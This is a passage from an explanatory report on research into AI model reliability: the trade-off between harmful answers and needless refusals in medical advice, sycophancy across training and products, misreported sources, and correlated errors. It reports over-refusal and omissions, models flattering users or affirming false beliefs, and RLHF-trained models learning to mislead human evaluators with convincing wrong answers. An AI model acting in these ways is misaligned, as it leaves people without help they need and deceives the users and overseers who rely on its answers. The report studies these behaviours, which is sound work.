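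Kirgis and colleagues also compared their early-October API results for GPT-5 with the mid-August results of the original test's creator. In August, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. In October, the proportions were reversed, although the model's name in the API had not changed. The most likely cause is OpenAI's 3 October update to ChatGPT's default model. If so, the reversal is some outside confirmation that the update worked. A study of "GPT-5" could have found more harmful than helpful behaviour, or the opposite, depending on the month.

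The study covers few conversations, and the two human graders agreed only moderately. Its twenty-turn conversations are also short compared with those in news reports about chatbots and delusions, in which people often talked for hours at a time. OpenAI says its safeguards can fall short in long conversations. It also says its October models stayed over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations about self-harm and suicide, but no outsider has run that test.

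### Saying too much and saying too little

A model can avoid every unsafe answer by refusing to discuss health, but whether that is safer depends on what the person does next. Someone who asks about chest pain and gets no answer may call a doctor or may go to bed without seeking help.

Choosing whether to answer or refuse is like choosing whether to guess or abstain, except that the risk is a harmful answer instead of a wrong one. If a harmful answer is ten times as bad as a needless refusal, the model should refuse whenever the risk of harm is above about 9%. If the two are equally bad, it should refuse only above 50%. Training a model to treat harmful answers as worse will therefore produce fewer of them but more needless refusals. To reduce both, the model has to become better at telling which answers are dangerous.

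The tests in this section penalise different errors. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* penalises models for giving advice that should come from a professional, while most of the severe errors in NOHARM come from saying too little. A model that moved from "talk to your doctor" to detailed suggestions would probably do worse on the first test and better on the second. Both tests could be right, because the first concerns distressed people alone with a chatbot and the second concerns doctors asking for a full plan.

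Within NOHARM, the two faults trade off. Completeness is the share of cases in which a model recommended every important action. Restraint is, roughly, the share of its reasonable suggestions that were clearly worthwhile. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest restraint of all the models in the first version, 69.3%, and the lowest completeness, 28.2%. Models and combinations of models with higher restraint tended to be less complete (a correlation of −0.69), and the safest overall had middling restraint.

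*IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm from a model's advice separately from the harm from what it leaves out. Higher scores are worse, and the two columns are best read separately because a point in one may not be as serious as a point in the other.

| Model | Harm from advice given | Harm from omission |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.09 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus | 0.16 | 0.79 |
| Mistral Large | 0.61 | 0.86 |
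| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.60 | 2.28 |

GPT-5.2 gave the least harmful advice of these four but left out more than Claude Opus or Mistral Large did, as one would expect if its developer had mainly penalised harmful answers. Llama 4 Maverick did badly on both measures, so leaving things out did not prevent it from giving bad advice. Claude Opus came closest to doing well on both, but it was also the judge model, and its scores may have been biased towards its own style.

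OpenAI has tried to soften the choice between answering fully and refusing with a training method it calls safe completions. The model learns to give as much help as it safely can, for example a general explanation without the details that could hurt somebody. This should reduce refusals, but it can also replace them with omissions that are harder for users to notice, because a partial answer can seem complete.

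A similar trade-off applies to deciding who needs urgent care. A model that sends every patient to hospital never misses an emergency, but its advice is useless. Cortico Health's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, a small project, scores models so that they can be compared with this policy. On 900 cases, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73.5, and the next four, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored between 68.5 and 71.1, too close to separate from it. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, from 2024, scored −116.6, worse than sending everyone to hospital. So at least on this test, the best models of 2026 seem able to tell dangerous cases from harmless ones.

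## Are models becoming more or less likely to flatter and agree?

Sycophancy covers several behaviours that do not all change together. A model may abandon a correct answer, for example by changing the capital of Australia from Canberra to Sydney when a student replies "I don't think that's right". It may endorse a false belief, as when the student opens with "I think it's Sydney" and the model agrees. It may also validate a user's conduct, for example by praising him for putting himself first when he skipped his sister's wedding because he disliked the seating plan. In this last case, there is no answer key to show that the model was wrong.

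A model that changes its answer is sometimes correcting a mistake. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls a change from a correct answer to a wrong one regressive and the opposite change progressive. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which models behaved sycophantically in 58.2% of medical and mathematical cases but went from right to wrong in only 14.7%. Many of the other cases were presumably corrections, so a model that gives in to users less often is not necessarily more accurate.

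### Agreement and model size

The idea that sycophancy grows with scale comes from *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, which Perez and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022. They gave models a short biography of a user that included an opinion, such as a researcher's belief that her field was on the right track, then asked about the same subject. Some models sided with the user more than 90% of the time, and larger models did so more often, according to Klem and Peters (2026) in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*. Base models did it too, and preference training made little difference. Perez and colleagues thought this might come from the training text, because people on discussion sites often talk to others who share their views.

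*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 rerun of one of these tests on OpenAI's base models that found little or no sycophancy at any size. The largest base model sided with the user about 54% of the time, where chance is 50%, while one post-trained model did so more than 90% of the time. Matching the prompt's wording more closely to the original barely changed the result, so the two companies' base models probably differed. Google researchers later found sycophancy in base PaLM models with 62 billion parameters or more, and it increased with both model size and post-training.

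Each of these results covers one company's models. In *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) separated the effect of size from that of post-training by testing 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters, including 23 pairs of a base model and its post-trained version. They tested each model only on questions it could answer. They offered it the right answer and a plausible wrong one, and added a sentence in favour of the wrong one.

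| Added sentence | Share of answers that switched to the wrong option |
|---|---|
| An expert endorses the wrong answer | 55% |
| The user is very sure of the wrong answer | 47% |
| A random person endorses it | 46% |
| The user offers money for it | 33% |
| Most people believe it | 21% |
| The user is very unsure but leans towards it | 17% |
| The user gives only an identity, such as "professor" | under 1% |

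Whether a model switches depends on how firmly it held the right answer and on how far the sentence pushes it. De Marez and colleagues measure firmness as

margin = ln P(right answer) − ln P(wrong answer)

The model switches when the push is larger than the margin. If it gives the right answer a probability of 90% and the wrong one 10%, the margin is 2.2. A push of 1.5 lowers its confidence to about 67% and it keeps its answer, but a push of 3 makes it switch. A model that started at 99% has a margin of 4.6 and would keep its answer in both cases.

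On identical questions, base models switched answers under pressure 23.3% of the time and post-trained models 16.3%. Post-training reliably made models with more than 7 billion parameters more robust, but it sometimes helped smaller models slightly and sometimes made them much less robust. Larger post-trained models switched less often than smaller ones, while the rate among base models hardly changed with size. Larger base models favored correct answers more strongly, but pressure also shifted them slightly more.

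Post-training helped mainly by widening the margin. Relative to the spread of each model's margins, it did not make models detectably harder to push. The resistance therefore comes from greater confidence, and De Marez and colleagues warn that correcting overconfidence might weaken it. Their comparison of base and post-trained models used only 87 distinct questions, and the test gave models two lettered options, which real users don't do.

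### Following models through training

Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from base models to released assistants, and found that two forms of sycophancy begin at different stages. Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt and ranked the sources of those claims, giving more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. Post-training kept most of this ranking and widened the differences in several model families.

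The tendency to abandon answers in conversation mostly appeared after pretraining. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their correct answers. The released models gave up more than half of the correct answers they held loosely and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. Naming an alternative had an even stronger effect. Post-trained models adopted the user's answer on 12% to 52% of the questions they knew if the user wrote "I think the answer is B" before they answered, and on 61% to 100% if the user wrote it afterwards. Most of them gave up firm answers almost as readily as loose ones, which suggests they were complying with the user rather than weighing evidence.

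In the Tülu 3 family, the model gave way to users most after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training reduced this tendency. In OLMo 2, each stage of post-training made the model more likely to give way.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested far more models, 741 versions from 30 lineages, and disagree about where the behaviour starts. They gave each model a short moral account, such as one about someone putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy, and wrote the model's first verdict themselves. They then measured how often the model changed that verdict when the user objected, minus how often it did so after a neutral remark. In most lineages, models already gave way to objections before post-training. Between the base model and the final version, this rate typically changed by 11 percentage points, rising in some lineages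 and falling in others.

The two studies may both be right. Yao and colleagues tested whether models kept factual answers they had chosen, while Huang and Cai tested whether models kept moral verdicts written by someone else, which models may drop more easily. Pretraining has also changed. OLMo 3's developers added text containing instructions partway through pretraining, and within 2,000 training steps the extra rate of giving way rose from 24 to 59 points. Models now learn some of what developers used to teach in post-training earlier, so a base model from 2026 may behave more like an assistant than one from 2022.

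Average rates also don't show which questions a model gives way on. Huang and Cai tried to predict those questions for the released Tülu 3 model with 8 billion parameters. Using a version of the same model saved after preference training as a predictor removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, but using another model trained from the same base removed only 19%. Two assistants with the same base and similar average scores can therefore fail on different questions.

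### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained that it had become absurdly flattering. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* summarises OpenAI's explanation that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings weakened other rewards that had kept sycophancy in check.

OpenAI's automated tests did not detect the problem, and its testers had been asked to check tone and style but not sycophancy. Some of them felt the model was slightly "off". But in A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one, users rated the new version well, and OpenAI released it. A few days later, the company went back to an earlier version.

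Willison, who blogs about language models, praised OpenAI's longer follow-up for explaining how it builds and tests updates. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since its launch, so results reported for GPT-4o, like those for GPT-5, can describe different versions of the model.

### Training for warmth

A developer can also make a model more sycophantic without rewarding agreement. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer without changing their content. They then fine-tuned five models, including Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, to imitate the warmer replies.

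The warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a user's false belief. When a user wrote that he felt down and thought the Earth was flat, an original model corrected him, while a warm one sympathised and told him he was right.

Across four tests of factual, medical and conspiracy questions, warmth training added 7.4 percentage points to the error rate on plain questions. It added 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. The increase would look modest in standard tests, because they seldom include sad or mistaken users.

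To check whether fine-tuning itself was the cause, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. Error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. The warm models did about as well as the originals on general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Instructing a model to be warm, without any training, produced a weaker and less consistent effect.

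This is good evidence that warmth and agreement go together in these models, but not that every warm assistant must be inaccurate. The models date from 2024, the training method was simple, and companies can reward accuracy as well as warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists.

### How often models validate people now

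Cheng and colleagues published the best-known measurement of sycophancy in *Science* in 2026. When users described their own actions, the 11 models tested affirmed those actions 49% more often than people did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, sycophantic replies made people less willing to repair a conflict and more inclined to rely on the model.

The 49% figure compares models with people, so it is not a failure rate. Some of the extra approval may have been deserved, and strangers on the internet can be harsher than a good adviser. The effect on people is also uncertain. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports experiments in which even chatbots deliberately made more sycophantic did not push participants' choices further apart.

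Klem and Peters tested newer models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be at fault. A judge model marked whether each reply validated the poster, softened its criticism or accepted the poster's account of the situation. For another 1,000 conflicts, Klem and Peters gave the models each person's side in separate conversations, and counted a model as sycophantic if it told both people they were not at fault.

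| Sycophantic results, all four measures combined | Consumer app | API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |

Three of the four models were more sycophantic in their public apps than through their APIs. Klem and Peters cite a review in which 96% of 113 studies of sycophancy had relied mainly on APIs, so the literature may understate what ordinary users see. Klem and Peters could not tell which feature of the apps was responsible. The measured rates of sycophancy also include some ordinary politeness, since a kind reply to someone who behaved badly may reasonably soften its criticism. Telling both sides of a quarrel that they are blameless is harder to defend, and DeepSeek did that in 82.3% of cases through the API and 43.0% in its app.

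Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an automatic classifier to measure sycophancy in about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them, but the rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of all the conversations and about a third of the sycophantic ones. In the sycophantic conversations about relationships, Claude typically agreed that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side, or helped somebody read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

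Users also pushed back more often in conversations about relationships (21%) than in other conversations (15%). Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. The overall rate is also given as 9%, but the two 9% figures can't both be exact, because the overall rate has to lie between the rates with and without pushback.

These rates are far below Klem and Peters' because Anthropic sampled ordinary requests for guidance, while the Reddit posts came from people others had already judged to be at fault. Anthropic's figures are closer to what a typical Claude user encounters, but a Claude model did the grading, and Claude users are not typical of the public.

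### Which way the rates are moving

Many people expect models to abandon correct answers less often but agree more with users' preferences. Some evidence supports the first expectation, since larger post-trained models stick to facts more firmly, at least among open models up to 32 billion parameters. But no comparison here applies the same pushback test to successive generations of commercial models, and recent models still differ widely. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time.

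Part of the apparent progress, including Opus 5's low rate, may be stubbornness. The researchers also presented the same suggestions as coming from a source they described as reliable. In half of the questions, the suggestion was right and the model's first answer was wrong. Sonnet 5 took the reliable source's advice 98% of the time, and Opus 5 took it only 27% of the time. Across the models tested, those that deferred less to users also tended to be less willing to revise their answers for good reasons.

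Evidence that agreement with preferences has strengthened is thinner. In Queen and Zou's re-test of older findings, models' praise had come to follow the user's preferences more closely. Other results show little change or a decline:

- *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* plotted models by release date. Every model gave more reasons for the user's view than against it. The earliest were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but the small rise since 2024 could easily be chance (p = 0.136).
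- *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash agreed with users' opinions much less than ChatGPT-3.5 had. They more often took a neutral position instead.
- In the audit of delusional conversations by Kirgis and colleagues, GPT-5's flattery in ChatGPT was about half as intense as GPT-4o's.
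- Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance, and less often in other subjects too.

Anthropic made its test deliberately hard by having the new model continue conversations in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic, as if the earlier replies were its own. This makes it harder for the new model to stop being sycophantic, but, as with OpenAI's crisis tests, the choice of cases favours the newer model.

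Models seem to have become better at resisting pressure to agree with false claims as a result of size and post-training. They still often validate users, with no clear long-term trend, though particular updates have sharply raised or lowered the rate.

### What user approval rewards

Training on users' approval could explain why validation is harder to remove than factual errors. Suppose a developer's reward is C + w × A, where C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, A is the user's approval, and w is the weight on approval. If agreeing with a mistaken user raises A by 0.3 but lowers C from 1 to 0, it increases the reward only when w is above about 3.3. When a user asks whether he was right to skip a wedding, no program can check the answer, so agreeing doesn't lower C and increases the reward at any w above zero.

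Several findings fit this account. Sharma and colleagues, cited by De Marez and colleagues, found that matching a user's stated views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* describes an experiment in which people trusted agreeable models more and rated them as less biased. They also became more certain of their opinions, so their approval was a poor guide to whether the model had served them well. The GPT-4o update is the closest to a direct test, since OpenAI in effect raised w and its model became more flattering. But OpenAI changed a whole product, not one variable in an experiment, and the only explanation of the cause comes from the company itself.

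Approval cannot be the whole explanation. Base models, which no user has rated, already defer to claims in a prompt. In the Tülu 3 family, supervised fine-tuning, which only teaches models to imitate example answers, produced more capitulation than the preference training that followed. The warm models also learned by imitation. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people's writing may already pair warmth with avoiding disagreement, in which case a model could learn the habit without being rewarded for it.

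Anthropic trained Opus 4.7 with a different signal. Claude wrote two replies to each invented relationship scenario, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles. Sycophancy fell, as one would expect if user approval had been part of the problem. But Anthropic changed many other things between the two models and says it can't tell how much this training contributed.

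Rewarding both correctness and approval can also teach a model to disagree so gently that the user misses it. Klem and Peters found softened criticism more often in the app than through the API for all four models. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study with 300 crowdworkers, people sometimes read a model's pushback on a factual error as neutral or even as agreement. An automatic grader could count such a reply as honest even though the user thinks the model agreed.

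## Are the errors that remain harder to notice?

An error is hard to notice when people's usual checks don't reveal it. Someone who confirms that a cited paper exists may not read far enough to see that it never makes the claim. Someone who checks only the first few sentences of a long answer will miss a mistake near the end. A fluent explanation can convince a careful reader even when it is wrong, and a second language model used to check the first may make the same mistake. Any of these errors could become more common while a developer's published error rate falls.

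### Real sources, unsupported claims

In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested whether the sources that models cite support what the models attribute to them. They assembled 950 opening questions, 250 each about law, research papers and medical guidelines and 200 about programming. The questions about research papers came from abstracts of papers published up to 2023, half of them little known (5 to 30 citations) and half famous (more than 1,000). Another language model played the user and asked two follow-up questions, so every conversation had three turns. The tested models were instructed to cite a source for each factual claim.

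A judge model took up to five claims from each reply, searched the web for the cited sources and read the full text where it could. A claim counted as a hallucination if its source did not exist exactly as cited or did not fully support it. For example, one model wrote that the SimpleQA test covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the right paper, but that paper stresses that the test's answers should not change over time. Programming answers rarely cite sources, so for those Fan and colleagues counted replies with at least one invented package, function or installation command.

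| Share that failed | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 77% | 97% | 95% | 71% | 85% |
| GPT-5 mini | 64% | 93% | 93% | 55% | 76% |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 91% | 93% | 50% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46% | 79% | 73% | 37% | 59% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 34% | 75% | 74% | 32% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, web search | 36% | 53% | 49% | 16% | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 93% | 96% | 63% | 80% |
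| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52% | 87% | 86% | 37% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 84% | 86% | 26% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 33% | 30% | 29% | 29% | 30% |

Larger models failed less often within each family, and GPT-5.2 did clearly better than GPT-5, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. Size helped most in law and programming. On research questions, the gap was only about six points between GPT-5 nano and GPT-5, but nearly twelve between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. Web search halved Opus 4.5's average failure rate but made it slightly worse at programming. Gemini 3 Pro failed 61.9% of the time on average, and the open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai averaged between 76% and 80%. The comparison includes no models released after December 2025, so it does not show how often systems such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 misreport their sources.

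The 84% failure rate includes true claims that the model attached to the wrong paper and claims that the source only partly supports, so it is not the share of claims that were false. Without search, the models also had to produce exact citations from memory, which few users would ask of them. The rates are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often an ordinary answer is wrong.

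For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report faulty references and unsupported content separately. The last two columns show all failed claims minus those with a faulty reference, which leaves the claims in which the model cited a real source correctly but misreported it.

| Research questions | Faulty reference | Content not supported | Real source, unsupported content | Its share of all failures |
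|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 47.2% | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, web search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 46.2% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 22.6% | 76% |

A user who checks only whether the references are correct would catch 46% of Opus 4.5's failures without search, but only 24% with it. In that sense the remaining errors are harder to notice. But with search, the rate of errors that this check misses stayed about the same for GPT-5.2 Thinking and halved for Opus 4.5. Their share of failures rose because most of the faulty references disappeared.

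Fan and colleagues think content is harder to get right because paper titles and function names appear all over the web, while the details of a paper or function usually appear only in the full text. Search doesn't fully solve this, partly because many papers are PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. Claude cited encyclopedias much more often than GPT did, and GPT cited more research papers, so Opus 4.5's lower rate may partly reflect easier sources.

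These errors also take a long time to find. Two postgraduate students needed around ten hours to check just over 120 claims, because they first had to understand the papers. They agreed on 92.5% of judgements about content, and the judge model agreed with their joint verdicts on 87.9%. The audits that count fabricated references in published papers would miss these errors, because a search for the cited title finds a real paper.

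In a separate test of 350 short questions, models tended to decline when asked about invented artworks and papers but guessed about real, little-known ones. Most models did write instructions for invented software packages. A wrong answer about a real but obscure painting is harder to catch than one about an invented painting, because anyone who looks up the real painting will find that it exists.

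### Errors late in a conversation

In law, research and medicine, the models' failure rates rose as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues argue that models build on their own earlier mistakes because each reply continues from the whole conversation so far. On the research questions, GPT-5 gave 299 faulty references in its first replies and later repeated 16 of them, while GPT-5.2 gave 166 and repeated 34.

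Repetition can't be the whole explanation, since even GPT-5.2 did not repeat four-fifths of its faulty references. The follow-up questions may also have asked for finer details, which models get wrong more often. The rate fell over time in programming. Requests there usually narrow from building something to fixing a single function, according to Fan and colleagues.

### Errors late in an answer

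Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, looked for the same pattern within single answers and concluded that larger models deteriorate faster. The study covers 11 open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen3, OLMo 3 and Llama 3 families. Claude, with web search, split each answer into claims and marked which ones it could support. Each claim then received a position from 0 (the start of the answer) to 1 (the end), and a statistical fit estimated the share of unsupported claims at both points. Chakrabarti's measure is the relative rise between them:

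degradation = (share at the end − share at the start) ÷ share at the start

The table shows results for the Qwen3 models on LongFact++, a set of open-ended factual prompts. The last two columns are approximate values calculated from the first two.

| Parameters | Unsupported at the start | Degradation | Unsupported at the end | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63.0% | 14% | 72% | 9 |
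| 1.7 billion | 38.3% | 49% | 57% | 19 |
| 4 billion | 26.5% | 87% | 49% | 23 |
| 8 billion | 21.2% | 97% | 42% | 20 |
| 14 billion | 18.7% | 82% | 34% | 15 |
| 32 billion | 11.1% | 153% | 28% | 17 |

From the start of an answer to its end, the largest model's error rate has by far the greatest relative rise, but the model is more accurate than every smaller one at both points. Its last claims are about as reliable as the 4-billion-parameter model's first ones. In percentage points, the rise is largest for the 4-billion-parameter model and shows no steady trend with size.

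Chakrabarti reports that degradation grows up to 39-fold with scale, which matches the figures for biographies, where it rises from 5.8% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model to 229.6% for the largest. Part of this growth comes from dividing by the starting rate of unsupported claims, which makes any rise look larger when that rate is small. The smallest Qwen3 model started with 97% of the claims in its biographies unsupported, so it could not have got more than about 3% worse. A model that starts at 14% has far more room to deteriorate.

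Some of the effect remains when errors are measured in odds, which have no upper limit. Between the start and end of a LongFact++ answer, the odds that a claim was unsupported grew about 1.5-fold in the smallest Qwen3 model, 2.7-fold in the 4-billion-parameter one and 3.1-fold in the largest. Larger models therefore deteriorate somewhat faster by this measure, but most of the difference is among the small ones. In biographies, the 4-billion-parameter model deteriorated fastest.

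Answers also tend to begin with the best-known facts. A biography usually opens with the person's profession and reaches minor prizes later, so a model that knows only the famous facts would make more errors towards the end even if earlier errors did not cause later ones. The statistical fit accounts for differences in difficulty between topics, but not for the order of facts within an answer.

### How one mistake could lead to another

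Chakrabarti's explanation starts from the fact that a model writes one token at a time and then treats what it has written as given. To measure when a model goes wrong, the study compares its probability for each possible next token with that of a larger model, usually from the same family:

δ = ln P(model) − ln P(larger model)

The average of δ over the tokens the model might write shows how far the two models disagree overall. The variance of δ, which Chakrabarti calls risk, shows how unevenly the disagreement is spread. Two models may agree on most ways to continue "She was born in" but disagree sharply about one town. The two parts add up:

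average of δ² = (average of δ)² + variance of δ

Both parts shrink as models grow, but the variance shrinks more slowly, so its share of the total rose from 31% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model to 49% in the 14-billion-parameter one. Larger models agree with the reference more often, and their remaining disagreements are more concentrated in a few places.

When a model begins its first unsupported claim, its uncertainty jumps, then halves within a single token. The variance takes roughly three to five tokens to halve. After writing the wrong town, for example, the model can continue the sentence fluently and confidently. The next claim is then more likely to be wrong too. In answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, the 8-billion-parameter model made an unsupported claim 29% of the time after a supported one and 50% of the time after an unsupported one. For the smallest model,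 the figures were 74% and 80%.

Mistakes might also cluster because the answer has reached a part of the topic the model doesn't know. To test for a causal effect, Chakrabarti altered the models' choices as they wrote, reducing the variance in their disagreement with a larger model while keeping the average disagreement fixed. Unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74% across six models. This is the best evidence for the mechanism, but the method steers the model away from tokens on which the larger model disagrees unusually strongly, so some of the gain may come from the larger model's knowledge. The method is also impractical as a remedy because the larger model has to run alongside.

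If the mechanism is right, these errors are harder for software to detect. One common detector, semantic entropy, samples several continuations and measures how much their meanings differ. Its warning signal was 28% to 34% weaker for unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first in a run, and the claims that followed another were nearly four times as numerous. People may be misled too. Someone who checks the opening of the 32-billion-parameter model's answer would find about one claim in nine unsupported and could reasonably trust the rest, where more than one in four are unsupported. The smallest model's opening is a better indication of the error rate in the rest of its answer.

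Chakrabarti is the only author, no human checked Claude's labels, and the models ran with their reasoning mode off. The deterioration within answers appeared in all three families, so it is probably real for models of this type. It is unknown whether it holds for large assistants that reason before they answer.

### Errors that persuade

Preference training rewards answers that people approve of, and people sometimes approve of wrong answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studied models trained to answer questions and write programs using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widely used form of preference training. The reward was an imperfect measure of correctness. The paper concluded that the models had learned to exploit evaluators' weaknesses and to persuade them even when the answers were wrong.

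The researchers also tried a perfect reward, which a model earned only if its answer was correct or its program passed every test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the reward did not improve the models' explanations, which were generally unconvincing, and evaluators tended to mark the answers "unsure".

People can therefore approve of wrong answers and reject correct ones. A reader who can't check an answer directly has to judge it by its explanation, so training that makes explanations more convincing without making answers more accurate causes readers to miss errors they would otherwise have caught. These subtle errors are new, unlike the misreported sources in *HALLUHARD*, which were there before search removed the more obvious failures.

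The study is from 2024, and developers have since made much more use of rewards based on answers that a program can check, as in mathematics and coding. The problem should be smaller for those tasks, but it should persist where no program can check the answer, as with a legal opinion or a summary of medical evidence, because the developer has to rely on the approval of a person or a judge model.

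### Errors that models share

A user who doubts one model's answer might ask another model, and developers use judge models to grade millions of answers. Both checks work well only if the second model makes different mistakes from the first.

Different models often make the same errors. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, found that models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions were systematically correlated and used the pattern to sort models into groups. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) extended this to 349 models on one public leaderboard, 71 on another, and 20 models that rated résumés. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. Related models agreed most. For example, two Llama models from Meta gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions both missed. But a Google model and one from the company Writer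 matched on 99.9%, although neither company has announced a connection.

More accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often, especially when both models in a pair were accurate. This is worrying because developers want to use strong models to check other strong models. However, some of the agreement may come from the questions. Accurate models mostly miss hard questions, where one wrong option often looks right. A few questions also have a faulty answer key, so the best models can be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer.

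*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern in law. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was correct, but a majority vote among 15 models was right on only 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time.

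When models tend to make the same errors, checking one against another catches fewer of them. Suppose an assistant and a checker are each wrong on 10% of four-option questions, and the user accepts an answer when the two agree. If their errors were independent and they chose among the wrong options at random, they would agree on a wrong answer for only about 0.3% of questions, and the check would catch 97% of the assistant's errors. Now suppose the checker is also wrong on 60% of the questions the assistant misses, and 87% of those wrong answers match the assistant's. They would agree on a wrong answer for 5.2% of questions, and the check would catch only about half of the assistant's errors.

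On Li's open questions about obscure facts, when two models from different developers both got a question wrong, they hardly ever gave the same wrong answer. If two models invent a founding year, they will probably invent different ones, and the disagreement exposes the error. Checking against a second model is much less useful for catching a popular misconception or an attractive wrong option in a multiple-choice question.

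Shared errors can also distort the measurements. If a judge model grades from memory, it will tend to pass mistakes it would have made, and the measured error rate will be too low. If more accurate models share more errors, this bias grows as models improve, and part of a measured decline in errors could come from the grader. Judges that read the sources, as in *HALLUHARD*, should be less vulnerable.

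### Consistent and random errors

Users can also check a model against itself by asking the same question again. This exposes an error if the answer changes from one attempt to the next, but not if the model gives the same wrong answer every time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides errors along these lines:

error = bias² + variance

In a multiple-choice test, bias is a model's tendency to choose one particular wrong answer, and variance is its tendency to switch between answers. Error-incoherence is the paper's term for variance's share of the total error. The table calculates it for one question whose right answer is A, using a squared error of 2 for each wrong answer and 0 for each right answer.

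| The model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| A half of the time, B half of the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| A 90% of the time, B 10% of the time | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The researchers mainly wanted to know what kind of failure to expect from very capable systems. A failing system consistently pursues the wrong goal if bias dominates, while its failures look more like industrial accidents if variance does. Sohl-Dickstein suggested in 2023 that behaviour becomes less coherent as intelligence increases, and the paper takes its title from that idea. The researchers included a synthetic environment to see how the split changes with capability and difficulty, and variance came to dominate the error there as models grew.

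Results from a synthetic environment are weak evidence about released assistants. Chakrabarti also finds that variance makes up a growing share of the disagreement in real models, but measures it across possible next tokens, not across repeated answers. If the trend holds for assistants, asking the same question twice should become a more useful way to catch errors. Kalai and colleagues' remedy for SimpleQA, in which a model abstains if its two answers differ, depends on errors being random.

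Random errors are compatible with the evidence that models share their mistakes. Suppose two models each answer a question correctly 70% of the time and choose the same tempting wrong option the other 30%. Whenever both are wrong, they give the same answer, so comparing their answers would not reveal the error. Yet a user who asked one of them the question five times would see the answer change about 83% of the time.

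### Telling a change in kind from a change in what is left

Even if subtle errors make up a larger share of the remaining errors, they may not have become more common. Suppose an older model makes 20 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones in every 100 answers, and its replacement makes 5 of each. The subtle share rises from a third to half, although the number of subtle errors falls by half.

| Errors per 100 answers | Obvious | Subtle | Subtle share |
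|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 20 | 10 | 33% |
| Replacement that mainly loses the obvious errors | 2 | 8 | 80% |
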